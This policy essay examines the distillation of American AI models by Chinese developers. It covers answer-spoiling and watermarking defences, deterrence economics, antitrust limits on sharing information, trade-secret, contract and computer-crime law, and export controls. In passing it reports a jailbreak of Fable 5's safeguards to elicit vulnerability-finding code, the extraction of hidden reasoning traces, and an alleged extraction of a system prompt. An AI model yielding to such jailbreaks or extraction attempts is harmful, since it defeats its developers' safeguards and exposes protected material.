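On school mathematics problems, the method cut the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent, but it also cut the teacher's by 20 per cent. No company could sell a model weakened that much to everybody. Libon and colleagues then found that a simple clean-up of the collected answers, with no further access to the teacher, restored a significant part of the student's lost accuracy. They conclude that a defence can look effective or useless depending on how capable testers assume the distiller is, and that an overrated defence may do more harm than none if companies and lawmakers rely on it. Their models were small, so the percentages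 may not apply to Claude or GPT.

Better methods may come. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that earlier altered traces were either detectable or so obscure that a real user might find them unhelpful, and it offers a method that keeps the text coherent while still making the student model worse. But most published methods have been tested only against a distiller who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back, and the companies in the September advisory are more careful.

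The advisory nonetheless recommends altering answers, though only for suspects, and subtly enough that they do not notice. This spares most customers, but Stan objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to find out. How many there would be depends on how rare distillers are. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts, that 10,000 of them belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

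- distillers flagged: 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000
- honest customers flagged: 0.01 × 990,000 = 9,900

Even with a good detector, more than half of the accounts receiving spoiled answers would belong to honest customers. A customer whose account is closed by mistake can complain, but one who receives subtly wrong code may put it into a product. The agencies also warn that the Chinese companies test the answers they collect for signs of countermeasures, so they may well notice the spoiled answers before a small business does.

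Anthropic has already used a mild form of this. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, showed that its service silently added invented tool descriptions to some sessions. That is less troubling than spoiling the answer, because the customer still gets working code.

### Marking the text

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes watermarking as the main alternative to spoiling a student model's training. The provider puts a statistical mark in its model's answers and later looks for it in a suspect's model.

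In a common version, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model leans slightly towards one half. A reader notices nothing. A student that trains on enough of this text can pick up some of the lean. To test for it, the provider collects T words from the suspect model, counts the number G that fall in the favoured halves, and computes

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

Unmarked text should have a z-score close to zero. If 5,200 of 10,000 words are favoured, the z-score is 4, which unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 30,000 tests. Marking the text affects honest customers very little, because the lean towards favoured words can be slight.

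The result is good evidence that marked text got into the student's training data, but the text could have come through a reseller, the web or another distilled model. Rewording the answers with another model before training also weakens the mark. Proof after the copying has happened helps only if somebody can act against the developer who copied.

### The price of getting caught

AI companies can do little to a developer in Beijing beyond closing its accounts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, bases its case for government action on this. It argues that the Chinese companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service and went ahead because they expected the consequences to be trivial compared with the value of what they got.

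The reasoning fits in one line. A laboratory that cares only about money copies if

B > C + pF

where B is the benefit, C the cost of access, p the probability of detection and F the penalty on detection. Suppose that B is $50 million, C is $2 million and p is 0.9. The penalty then has to exceed

(50 − 2) / 0.9 ≈ 53

or about $53 million. These values are assumptions, though $2 million is roughly what MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost at 10,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens. Replacing 25,000 banned accounts at $20 apiece would cost half a million dollars, about a hundredth of the necessary penalty. Catching every distiller would make almost no difference, because raising p from 0.9 to 1 adds only $50,000 to the expected cost.

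Companies can, however, influence the other terms. Catching a distiller early leaves it with only part of the benefit, and altering answers reduces the value of everything it collects. The table keeps p at 0.9 and shows how each change affects the penalty still needed.

| Change in defences | Expected benefit | Access cost | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $2 million | $53 million |
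| Access costs ten times as much | $50 million | $20 million | $33 million |
| Altered answers remove four-fifths of the benefit | $10 million | $2 million | $9 million |
| Detected distillers get only a tenth of the answers | $9.5 million | $2 million | $8 million |

Detecting distillation quickly or giving less useful answers could achieve most of what a large fine would. Fast detection has that effect only if distillers cannot continue through new accounts, and so far they usually can. Raising the price of access is the least attractive option because honest customers would pay more too.

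IAPS also says that resellers earn more when they carry more traffic, and that they sell access to several providers' models, so a provider that drives a distiller away may only send it to a competitor. Moonshot, for example, switched to Google's and Meta's models. IAPS wants NIST, the US standards agency, to define minimum defences for smaller developers, cloud platforms and access services, which often lack the expertise to protect themselves.

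Companies also do not bear all of the harm that copying causes. Anthropic loses money if a rival copies Claude's programming skill, so it has good reason to protect it, but if a copied model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the loss. A company that considers only its revenue will spend too little on protecting abilities that are dangerous but sell poorly. CNAS still thinks model developers have strong incentives to prevent copying, because helping a competitor costs them more than they earn in API fees. It is more worried about the cloud companies, which earn money from Claude and GPT but also from hosting open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

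IAPS admits that people disagree about how serious the threat is, and recommends acting as a precaution. It argues convincingly that companies cannot punish anyone. That doesn't establish that a government should, because a penalty is justified only if the copying does enough harm to outweigh the penalty's drawbacks.

### Sharing what each company sees

A distiller can avoid detection by spreading its prompts across several providers. If a provider needs to see 10,000 variations of a prompt before it becomes suspicious, a distiller can send 8,000 each to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of them would notice, although together they would have received 24,000.

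Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had started to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Just Security notes that the exchange was still limited because the companies were unsure what they could share under antitrust law, which restrains agreements between competitors. It expects that courts would accept narrow sharing of security information, but company lawyers have to assess each case, and their caution slows the exchange. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to remove that deterrent.

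Caution about sharing customer information has some basis. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share lists of suspicious customers and all refuse to serve the companies on them, a wrongly listed company loses access to most of the market for leading models in a day. The three companies' terms also forbid using their models' answers to build a competitor, so a shared list could become a way to keep out an American start-up that has nothing to do with China. Sharing information about false accounts and stolen payment cards carries much less of this risk than sharing a list of companies that train models.

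American law settled a similar problem for ordinary cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) declared that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns", as CNAS quotes them. They reasoned that such information is technical and limited, and does not include prices. Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and with one another, and exempts such sharing from antitrust liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

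This safe harbour has two weaknesses for AI companies. It was written for threats such as malware and network intrusions, and CNAS thinks signs of distillation do not fit neatly into that group, since the distiller abuses a service that is on sale. It is also due to expire soon, on 30 September 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) explains that the Act had already lapsed twice, from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and for several days after 30 January 2026, which made it hard for companies to plan.

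A stopgap funding bill has since moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), so in early December the Act was still in force but had only days to run. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The dispute over a long renewal is unrelated to AI. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, will accept one only with a provision on speech.

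Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, want a separate exemption for AI, and introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) says the bill fills a gap because AI developers have no legal framework comparable to the one for cyber threats. The bill would cover sharing through the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), it would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they give written notice first.

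That second power may make the first harder to pass. The Trump administration has called AI companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Both objected to agreements to slow development, not to sharing the signs of a distillation campaign, and Congress could easily allow the sharing without the agreements.

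The Justice Department and FTC could also act without Congress. They were already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Even if antitrust law were clarified, the Stored Communications Act would still restrict what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear how far that exception covers sharing across an industry.

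CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that don't reveal the text itself. Members of an industry counterterrorism forum already share hashes of terrorist content. But distillers vary their prompts, and changing one word completely changes an ordinary hash. Companies would need to match the prompts' underlying template or also use account and network details.

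Contracts are another obstacle, because Amazon promises customers who use Claude on its cloud that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". Businesses with confidential data pay for that promise, and neither Anthropic nor an antitrust regulator can waive it. In June, the Frontier Model Forum also did not include xAI, whose Grok models are among those the agencies say Chinese companies distilled. CNAS wants xAI to join, American access services such as OpenRouter to take part, and the NSA to help companies identify who is behind anonymous accounts.

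This requires the government to provide some legal guidance and some intelligence, but not to punish anyone. That is much less than most people have in mind when they call distillation a matter for the state.

### The case for leaving it to engineers

Brockman gave no figures to support his view, and in the same week he told Bloomberg it was too early to say whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT. A company that cannot quickly tell whether it has been copied does not fully control the problem. But later events give his view some support. Better safeguards reportedly helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and slowed Moonshot's work, and this did not require an American penalty for distillation.

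The companies also only need to make distilling their own models a worse bargain than distilling the next-best alternative. Distilling an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 takes no false accounts, so B in the formula is only the extra value of Claude over the best open-weight teacher. If that value is $5 million rather than $50 million, the necessary penalty falls from $53 million to about $3 million, and a modest rise in the cost of access would remove the need for a penalty.

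A defence can also be useful if it works only temporarily. American models lead by only several months, so a measure that distillers take three months to get around may protect a good part of the lead. Providers can then change the measure, as email companies do with spam filters.

Distillers may adapt faster than the companies do. Libon and colleagues point out that researchers in related fields have repeatedly announced defences that worked against a fixed attacker but failed against one who adapted. By Anthropic's counts, copying rose enormously between February and July, while the company's defences were supposedly improving. A few delayed releases in the autumn are encouraging, but they are too recent to show that the companies have got ahead.

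### What the accusers stand to gain

The companies that ask for help are poor judges of how much they need. They sell the models that Chinese developers copy, they hold nearly all the evidence, and they would gain if the government restricted cheaper rivals. Axios reports that American businesses increasingly choose cheaper models such as Kimi, and that the administration has considered a trade listing that would effectively bar Americans from using Chinese models without a licence. Brockman said he had taken no part in talks with the administration about banning them, but OpenAI would benefit from a ban whether or not it had asked for one.

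Anthropic's position is the most awkward. In June it asked Congress to tighten export controls in response to Alibaba's campaign, while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked analysts how the accusation would affect the sale. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, said it could make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt that its profits would last, and he expected the doubt to dominate. If he is right, Anthropic had a financial reason to keep quiet about the copying, so it is less likely to have invented the campaigns. It still has a reason to present them as a danger to the country, because a security threat brings government help that a weak competitive position would not.

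CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies are themselves being sued by artists, authors and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally. A company that defends such training in court cannot easily tell Congress that it is theft for others to train on its model's answers, unless it bases its complaint on their use of false accounts.

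Anthropic's claims may be true even though it has a stake in them. It could let an outside examiner check its counts and attributions against a sample of its logs, under an agreement to keep customers' prompts and Anthropic's detection methods confidential.

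## What property and computer-crime law can reach

An AI company can close a distiller's accounts, but only a court can award damages or send someone to prison. Suppose an American provider bans a developer in Beijing for distilling its model. The developer turns to a reseller, which opens new accounts under false names. The developer collects the model's answers through those accounts for six months, then uses the answers to train its own model.

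Variant's *License to Distill* usefully splits distillation into two acts, getting access to a model's answers and training on them. Variant, an investment firm, wants distillation to remain available because it fears that a few companies will otherwise control the best AI. Lee, in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, also thinks the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access and what limits applied to that access. American law restricts access much more than training.

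### Who owns the answers

The developer has copied an enormous amount of text, but American copyright requires a human author, and Claude's answers don't have one. A federal court confirmed that this requirement applies to AI in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt is generally not enough to make the customer the author either. It also rejected the argument that the law had to change to counter foreign companies that distil American models, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*.

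Providers have in any case signed away whatever rights they might have in their models' output. Henderson and Lemley (2024) compared the main companies' terms in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. OpenAI assigned all its rights in the output, "if any", to the customer. Anthropic did the same for customers who complied with its terms. A distiller breaks those terms, so Anthropic could argue that it kept its rights in the answers that distiller received, but it probably had no rights in them to begin with.

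A provider might instead claim copyright in the weights and argue that the answers derive from them, as a film derives from a novel. Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights qualify, because an automated process creates them and they are functional rather than expressive. The billions the provider spent on training don't help its claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright.

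Patents protect inventions that do something, so they seem to suit AI better. But a provider would have to show that the student model's internal design falls within the patent's claims, and similar behaviour doesn't prove this, as Jenkins (2026) explains in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*. An applicant must also publish enough detail for others to reproduce the invention, as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes, and AI companies would rather keep them secret.

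### Forty-three million insurance quotes

American law defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. A model's weights easily meet this definition, but the developer in Beijing obtained only answers of the kind any customer can buy.

Liability also depends on how the information was acquired. The statute forbids "improper means", which include misrepresentation, but permits reverse engineering, such as buying a rival's product and taking it apart. A developer that pays for an account in its own name and studies the answers can plausibly call this reverse engineering, but one that uses false names has a much weaker case. Jenkins notes that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive also allows reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product unless a contract restricts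 it, and doubts that prompting a publicly sold service should be treated differently. Using false accounts would make it hard to call the acquisition lawful under EU law too.

The provider's best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), which concerned a website that gave the public life-insurance quotes from a private database. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, or nearly 11 million a day, which is more than three times the peak rate that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court held that taking so many by bot could still be improper, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could".

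Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to unauthorised distillation (*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, 2026). Tishler cites a theory that the secret is the whole of what the model has learned, which its owner has chosen to release only through controlled access. Another lawyer, Michael Ng, argues in Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026) that providers are "not powerless" even when many people can see a model's output.

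Sokhansanj answers that *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code, and distillation involves neither. The database point seems right, and it is a serious problem for the theory. Each insurance quote came out of the database, so a defendant with enough quotes had in effect rebuilt a large part of it. A distiller with 150 million answers has only training examples, and must use them to produce different weights in a different model. *Compulife* therefore helps a provider show that the collecting was improper, but not identify the secret the developer collected. Variant, which takes the claim more seriously than Sokhansanj does, notes that no court has treated mass outputs as a stand-in for the secrets behind them.

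### Recovered reasoning traces

Sokhansanj acknowledged in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic reported that several Chinese developers had recovered Claude's original reasoning traces. If the report is correct, the exception Sokhansanj described applies.

Traces fit the definition of a trade secret far better than answers do. Anthropic withholds them, which counts as a measure to keep them secret. Rivals clearly value them, and most attempts to extract them have failed, which suggests that outsiders can't readily get them. Tricking a model into revealing something its owner has withheld also looks less like ordinary reverse engineering.

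A defendant would still have decent replies. Many traces work through mathematics or programming problems whose solutions are already public, so a court might protect a large collection of traces but not any one of them. The defendant could also say that Anthropic guards its secret poorly if the right prompt can extract it, although the law requires only reasonable precautions. Tishler points out that a company accused of training on a rival's outputs may say it used them only to check its own model. The two activities produce similar traffic, so the provider would need evidence from inside the accused company to tell them apart.

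Related cases have begun to reach American courts. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that extracting data from its AI was both trade-secret theft and breach of contract (Patently-O, *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, 2025). It also sued Doximity, alleging that Doximity used fake health-professional credentials to extract OpenEvidence's system prompts, the hidden instructions that guide a model's answers. System prompts are short, identifiable texts, so even a win for OpenEvidence would help providers protect reasoning traces more than ordinary answers.

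### Promises and resellers

Besides the rule against training competing models, Anthropic's terms require accurate account details and forbid sharing credentials, reselling access without approval and bypassing protective measures. The operation in the example breaks nearly all of these rules, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. The reseller opened the accounts, so the provider's clearest claim is against the reseller. To hold the developer liable as well, the provider would have to show that the developer and the reseller acted together. The developer did accept the terms before its ban, however, and the provider could argue that this promise still applied after the account was closed.

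Courts may also refuse to enforce the rule against training. Federal copyright law can override a contract claim that amounts to copyright under another name. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a company that had scraped its users' posts. A federal judge in California threw out the claim, objecting that X was using its standard terms to create a "private copyright system" for material it did not own. AI companies likewise rely on standard terms and disclaim ownership of their models' answers. They have a somewhat better case than X, because customers pay for the API, while X's posts were free to view.

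Rules against false names and shared passwords are safer because they concern conduct rather than copying. But the provider must still show that breaking them caused it a loss. X failed on this point too, because the only real damage it described came from the copying and sale of the posts. A provider could point to unpaid bills or the cost of an investigation, but these losses would probably be trivial compared with the value of the copied ability.

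Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no model developer had ever sued for damages or an injunction under such terms. They suspected that the companies doubted they would win.

### Coming back after a ban

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and victims can also sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He broke his department's rules, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and an improper purpose does not make such access a crime under the Act.

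A customer who distils Claude from an account in its own name is in much the same position. It has broken a promise about how it would use the answers, but Anthropic had given it access. A ban changes this by withdrawing permission. According to Variant, courts in scraping cases have accepted that someone who loses access to a password-protected service and then returns, for instance through fake accounts, is using it without authorisation.

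Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo* as support. The defendants used other people's credentials to get past the authentication gate on a public state website and extract protected records. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld their convictions. A distillation case involving stolen API keys would look very similar. A case involving new accounts under invented names would be harder, because those accounts give the developer only what any other customer could get. Prosecutors would then have to rely mainly on the ban, and prove that the banned developer was behind the new accounts and knew it was no longer allowed to use the service. Anthropic's claim to have traced accounts to particular researchers would matter more in such a case than its counts of exchanges.

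Small changes in the facts make a large difference.

| How the developer gets the answers | Contract claim | CFAA claim |
|---|---|---|
| Account in its own name, never banned | Good, if courts enforce the rule against training rivals | Very weak |
| False accounts that it opens after a ban | Strong for the false details | Strong |
| A reseller's accounts, after a ban | Strong against the reseller, uncertain against the developer | Good, with proof of who sent the requests |
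| Transcripts that a reseller has stored | Mainly against the reseller | Very weak against the developer, which never used the provider's computers |

A Chinese developer that Anthropic has never banned by name falls somewhere between the first two rows. Anthropic's rule against serving Chinese companies is a term of service, but it also blocks access if the sign-up process enforces it.

A company suing under the CFAA must also show a loss of at least $5,000. Some courts count the cost of investigating an intrusion, which would surely exceed $5,000 in a campaign of this size, but others require harm to the computers themselves. Prosecutors may also be able to charge resellers with wire fraud for using fraudulent credentials and with money laundering for handling the payments, according to CNAS.

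### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a crime. For either of its two offences, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret, for example by fraud, or received one knowing it was stolen.

For economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one. The American agencies' statement in September that the Chinese campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" would not be enough, because a government can know what a company is doing without the company intending or knowing that the government will benefit.

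Ordinary trade-secret theft under the Economic Espionage Act doesn't require a government's involvement. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. A developer that distils Claude to compete with it easily meets these conditions. The Act can apply to foreigners abroad if an act that furthered the crime took place in the United States, and requests to American servers would probably count.

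Prosecutors must also prove that there was a trade secret, and must do so beyond reasonable doubt. Linwei Ding, the former Google employee convicted under the Act in January, had taken confidential files, so the jury could see what he had taken. Prosecutors might avoid this difficulty by charging an attempt or a conspiracy. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that these charges don't require a real trade secret, because the crime depends on what the defendants believed they were taking. Messages in which engineers discussed how to extract Claude's hidden reasoning would be useful evidence for such a charge. Just Security suggests that without such messages, the CFAA may be a more direct fit. Sanctions under the PAIP Act also depend on a finding of trade-secret theft, so they face the same uncertainty.

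### Fraud or theft

Congress could settle the matter by outlawing the copying itself. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress criminalise intentional distillation that violates a provider's terms, according to Just Security. Tishler's reading of *Compulife* would move the law partly in that direction without a new statute.

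Sokhansanj opposes both. He would rather treat the problem as fraud than create property rights in a model's answers, and he wants the government to help companies build CFAA cases. He fears that a definition of theft written with Chinese companies in mind would spread to private lawsuits between American companies.

The fear is reasonable, because under Jensen's proposal a provider could change what counts as a crime by editing its terms of service. The proposal would also have covered xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models, if xAI had no permission, and university researchers' training of small models on ChatGPT's answers.

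Tishler herself describes a start-up that builds a product on an open model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled it without permission. Trade-secret law can reach people who "had reason to know" that somebody had acquired a secret improperly. If extraction in aggregate were theft, September's advisory would arguably have given every American company using Kimi or Qwen reason to know of it. Variant says the American company Thinking Machines distilled Chinese open models for its Inkling model, and it expects American providers to try to stop domestic rivals from doing the same. A new property right would be easier to enforce against companies like these than against the developers in China whose conduct prompted it.

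Sokhansanj's approach leaves gaps, because a developer can gain the same abilities without lying, by buying stored transcripts or distilling openly through an account nobody has closed. If those abilities are dangerous, obtaining them without deception does little to reduce the danger. He accepts that stronger measures could be justified if research shows that distillation creates a serious safety risk, and wants CAISI to study this.

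In *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, Terry Guan, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues that copyright, trade secrets, patents and contract each fall short. As a compromise, Guan would let companies clone a model commercially without its owner's consent, but make them pay royalties based on use for about one to three years. This would give the provider some return without a permanent monopoly. But someone would have to detect the clone, measure its use and collect the money from a company in another country, so the scheme would do little about the developer in Beijing.

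On the present evidence, Sokhansanj's argument is more persuasive. The worst allegations centre on false accounts and evaded bans, and existing law already covers much of that conduct. Outlawing the copying itself would add little power over Chinese developers but would create a great deal of legal risk for everyone else.

### Other people's work

The charge of hypocrisy, that these companies also trained on other people's work, is easiest to make against Anthropic. It paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books in bulk from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) brought up the settlement when Anthropic made its February accusations. In August, units of Sony Music and Warner Music also sued the company (Axios, *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property*, 2026).

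The objection also has legal force. In the authors' case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic argued that training on books was fair use, which allows some copying without permission, especially for a new purpose. A distiller could make the same argument about Claude's answers. When Reddit sued over scraping in breach of its user agreement, Anthropic argued that federal copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. A judge disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to a state court, where Anthropic has raised the defence again. If Anthropic ever sued a distiller for breach of contract, it would have to argue that copyright law does not displace such claims.

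Some differences favour Anthropic. A distilled model competes directly with Claude, whereas a chatbot rarely replaces a novel, and harm to the original's market counts heavily in fair-use cases. Just Security adds that the Chinese developers relied on fraudulent accounts, and that people who think an American company has infringed their copyright can sue in an American court. The point about courts is the stronger one, because the authors got $1.5 billion and Anthropic has little prospect of collecting anything in Beijing. The point about fraud is less secure, because Reddit alleges that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance.

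In *Bartz*, the judge accepted that training on the books was fair use, but Anthropic paid to settle claims that it had obtained them through piracy. Sokhansanj would treat distillers in much the same way, so the double-standard objection only slightly weakens his approach.

### Defendants out of reach

Even a provider with a perfect case would struggle to collect damages from a Chinese company. An American court can order the company to pay, but it can seize only company assets within its reach, and Variant expects little help from China in collecting the rest. The provider could sue in China, but it would be asking a Chinese court to uphold a ban on Chinese customers. Criminal charges have the same problem. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, thinks the false-account campaigns probably violated the CFAA, but that prosecutions of people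 in China often can't be enforced.

Resellers are only slightly easier to catch. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI's models. Customers had used the models to make sexual deepfakes. CNAS reports that the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. Other resellers work from mainland China. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly and take payment through WeChat or Alipay.

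By early December 2026 no American AI company appeared to have sued a Chinese developer over distillation, and the Justice Department did not appear to have charged anyone with it. The department has been much more active in hardware cases. On 1 October it announced the arrest of a California business owner on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of restricted servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Smuggled to China* (2026)). That case involves physical goods and a defendant in the United States.

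An indictment over distillation could still be worthwhile. The accused would risk arrest if they travelled, and the government would have to specify accounts, dates and people, which it has not yet done in public. But nobody would cross-examine the witnesses unless a defendant came to court.

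## Export controls on models, computing power and access

Export controls require a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain things abroad. Because the rules bind the seller, the United States can enforce them against American companies even when a court can do little to the buyer, such as a developer in Beijing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations.

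### How a licence works

An exporter begins by classifying what it sells. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives sensitive items a code on its control list, and Nvidia's best AI chips come under 3A090. The exporter then checks whether that code requires a licence for the country of destination, the buyer or the intended use. These chips need a licence for China, and also for delivery elsewhere if the buyer has its headquarters in China, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May.

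If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. BIS publishes its review policy for each kind of application. An exporter can expect a refusal under a presumption of denial but has a real chance of approval under case-by-case review. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) switched Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review in January, so exporters are more likely to get a licence for it, though they need one in the same cases as before.

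The regulations can treat a transfer within the United States as an export. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a Chinese colleague, for example, this counts as an export to China, known as a deemed export. BIS can also act without writing a general rule, by sending a company an is-informed letter that immediately requires it to get a licence for a named item or customer. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

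These controls depend on an item reaching a foreign buyer, but someone distilling a model receives only its text output. To control distillation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to decide whether the item is the model's weights, the use of the running model or the text itself.

### The unenforced control on weights

Weights fit the export-control system best, because they are files that one person can send to another. BIS first put them on the control list in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published on 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office. The new code, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except models whose weights anyone could download. The rule also limited chip exports, with easy terms for close allies, refusals for countries of concern and quotas for most other countries (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM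 Mirage*).

Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS never enforced it but left the text in the regulations for another year and a half. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally removed most of it, including the code for model weights, on 19 November 2026.

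The control would have done almost nothing about distillation, because a distiller never receives the model's files. Anthropic would have needed a licence to run Claude in certain foreign data centres, or to give the files to some of its foreign engineers, but that requirement would not have stopped anyone from stealing them.

### The letter of 12 June

In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control the use of a model. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that invited but did not require developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities as the company's restricted model, Mythos 5, but stronger safeguards.

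Amazon researchers then bypassed those safeguards. They prompted Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating a flaw, according to the Free Press Journal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

The two sides disagree about how serious the discovery was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

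At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, while keeping its other models on sale.

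Lutnick gave two legal grounds for the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a power in the 2018 Act to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when an item might go to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground concerns copying, and distillation was not the government's stated reason. The second also fits the order badly, because the rule concerns the intelligence services of particular countries, while the order bars a Canadian accountant, for example, from using Fable. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

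On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before an agency identifies an emerging technology.

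Lutnick relented in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to its frontier models and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

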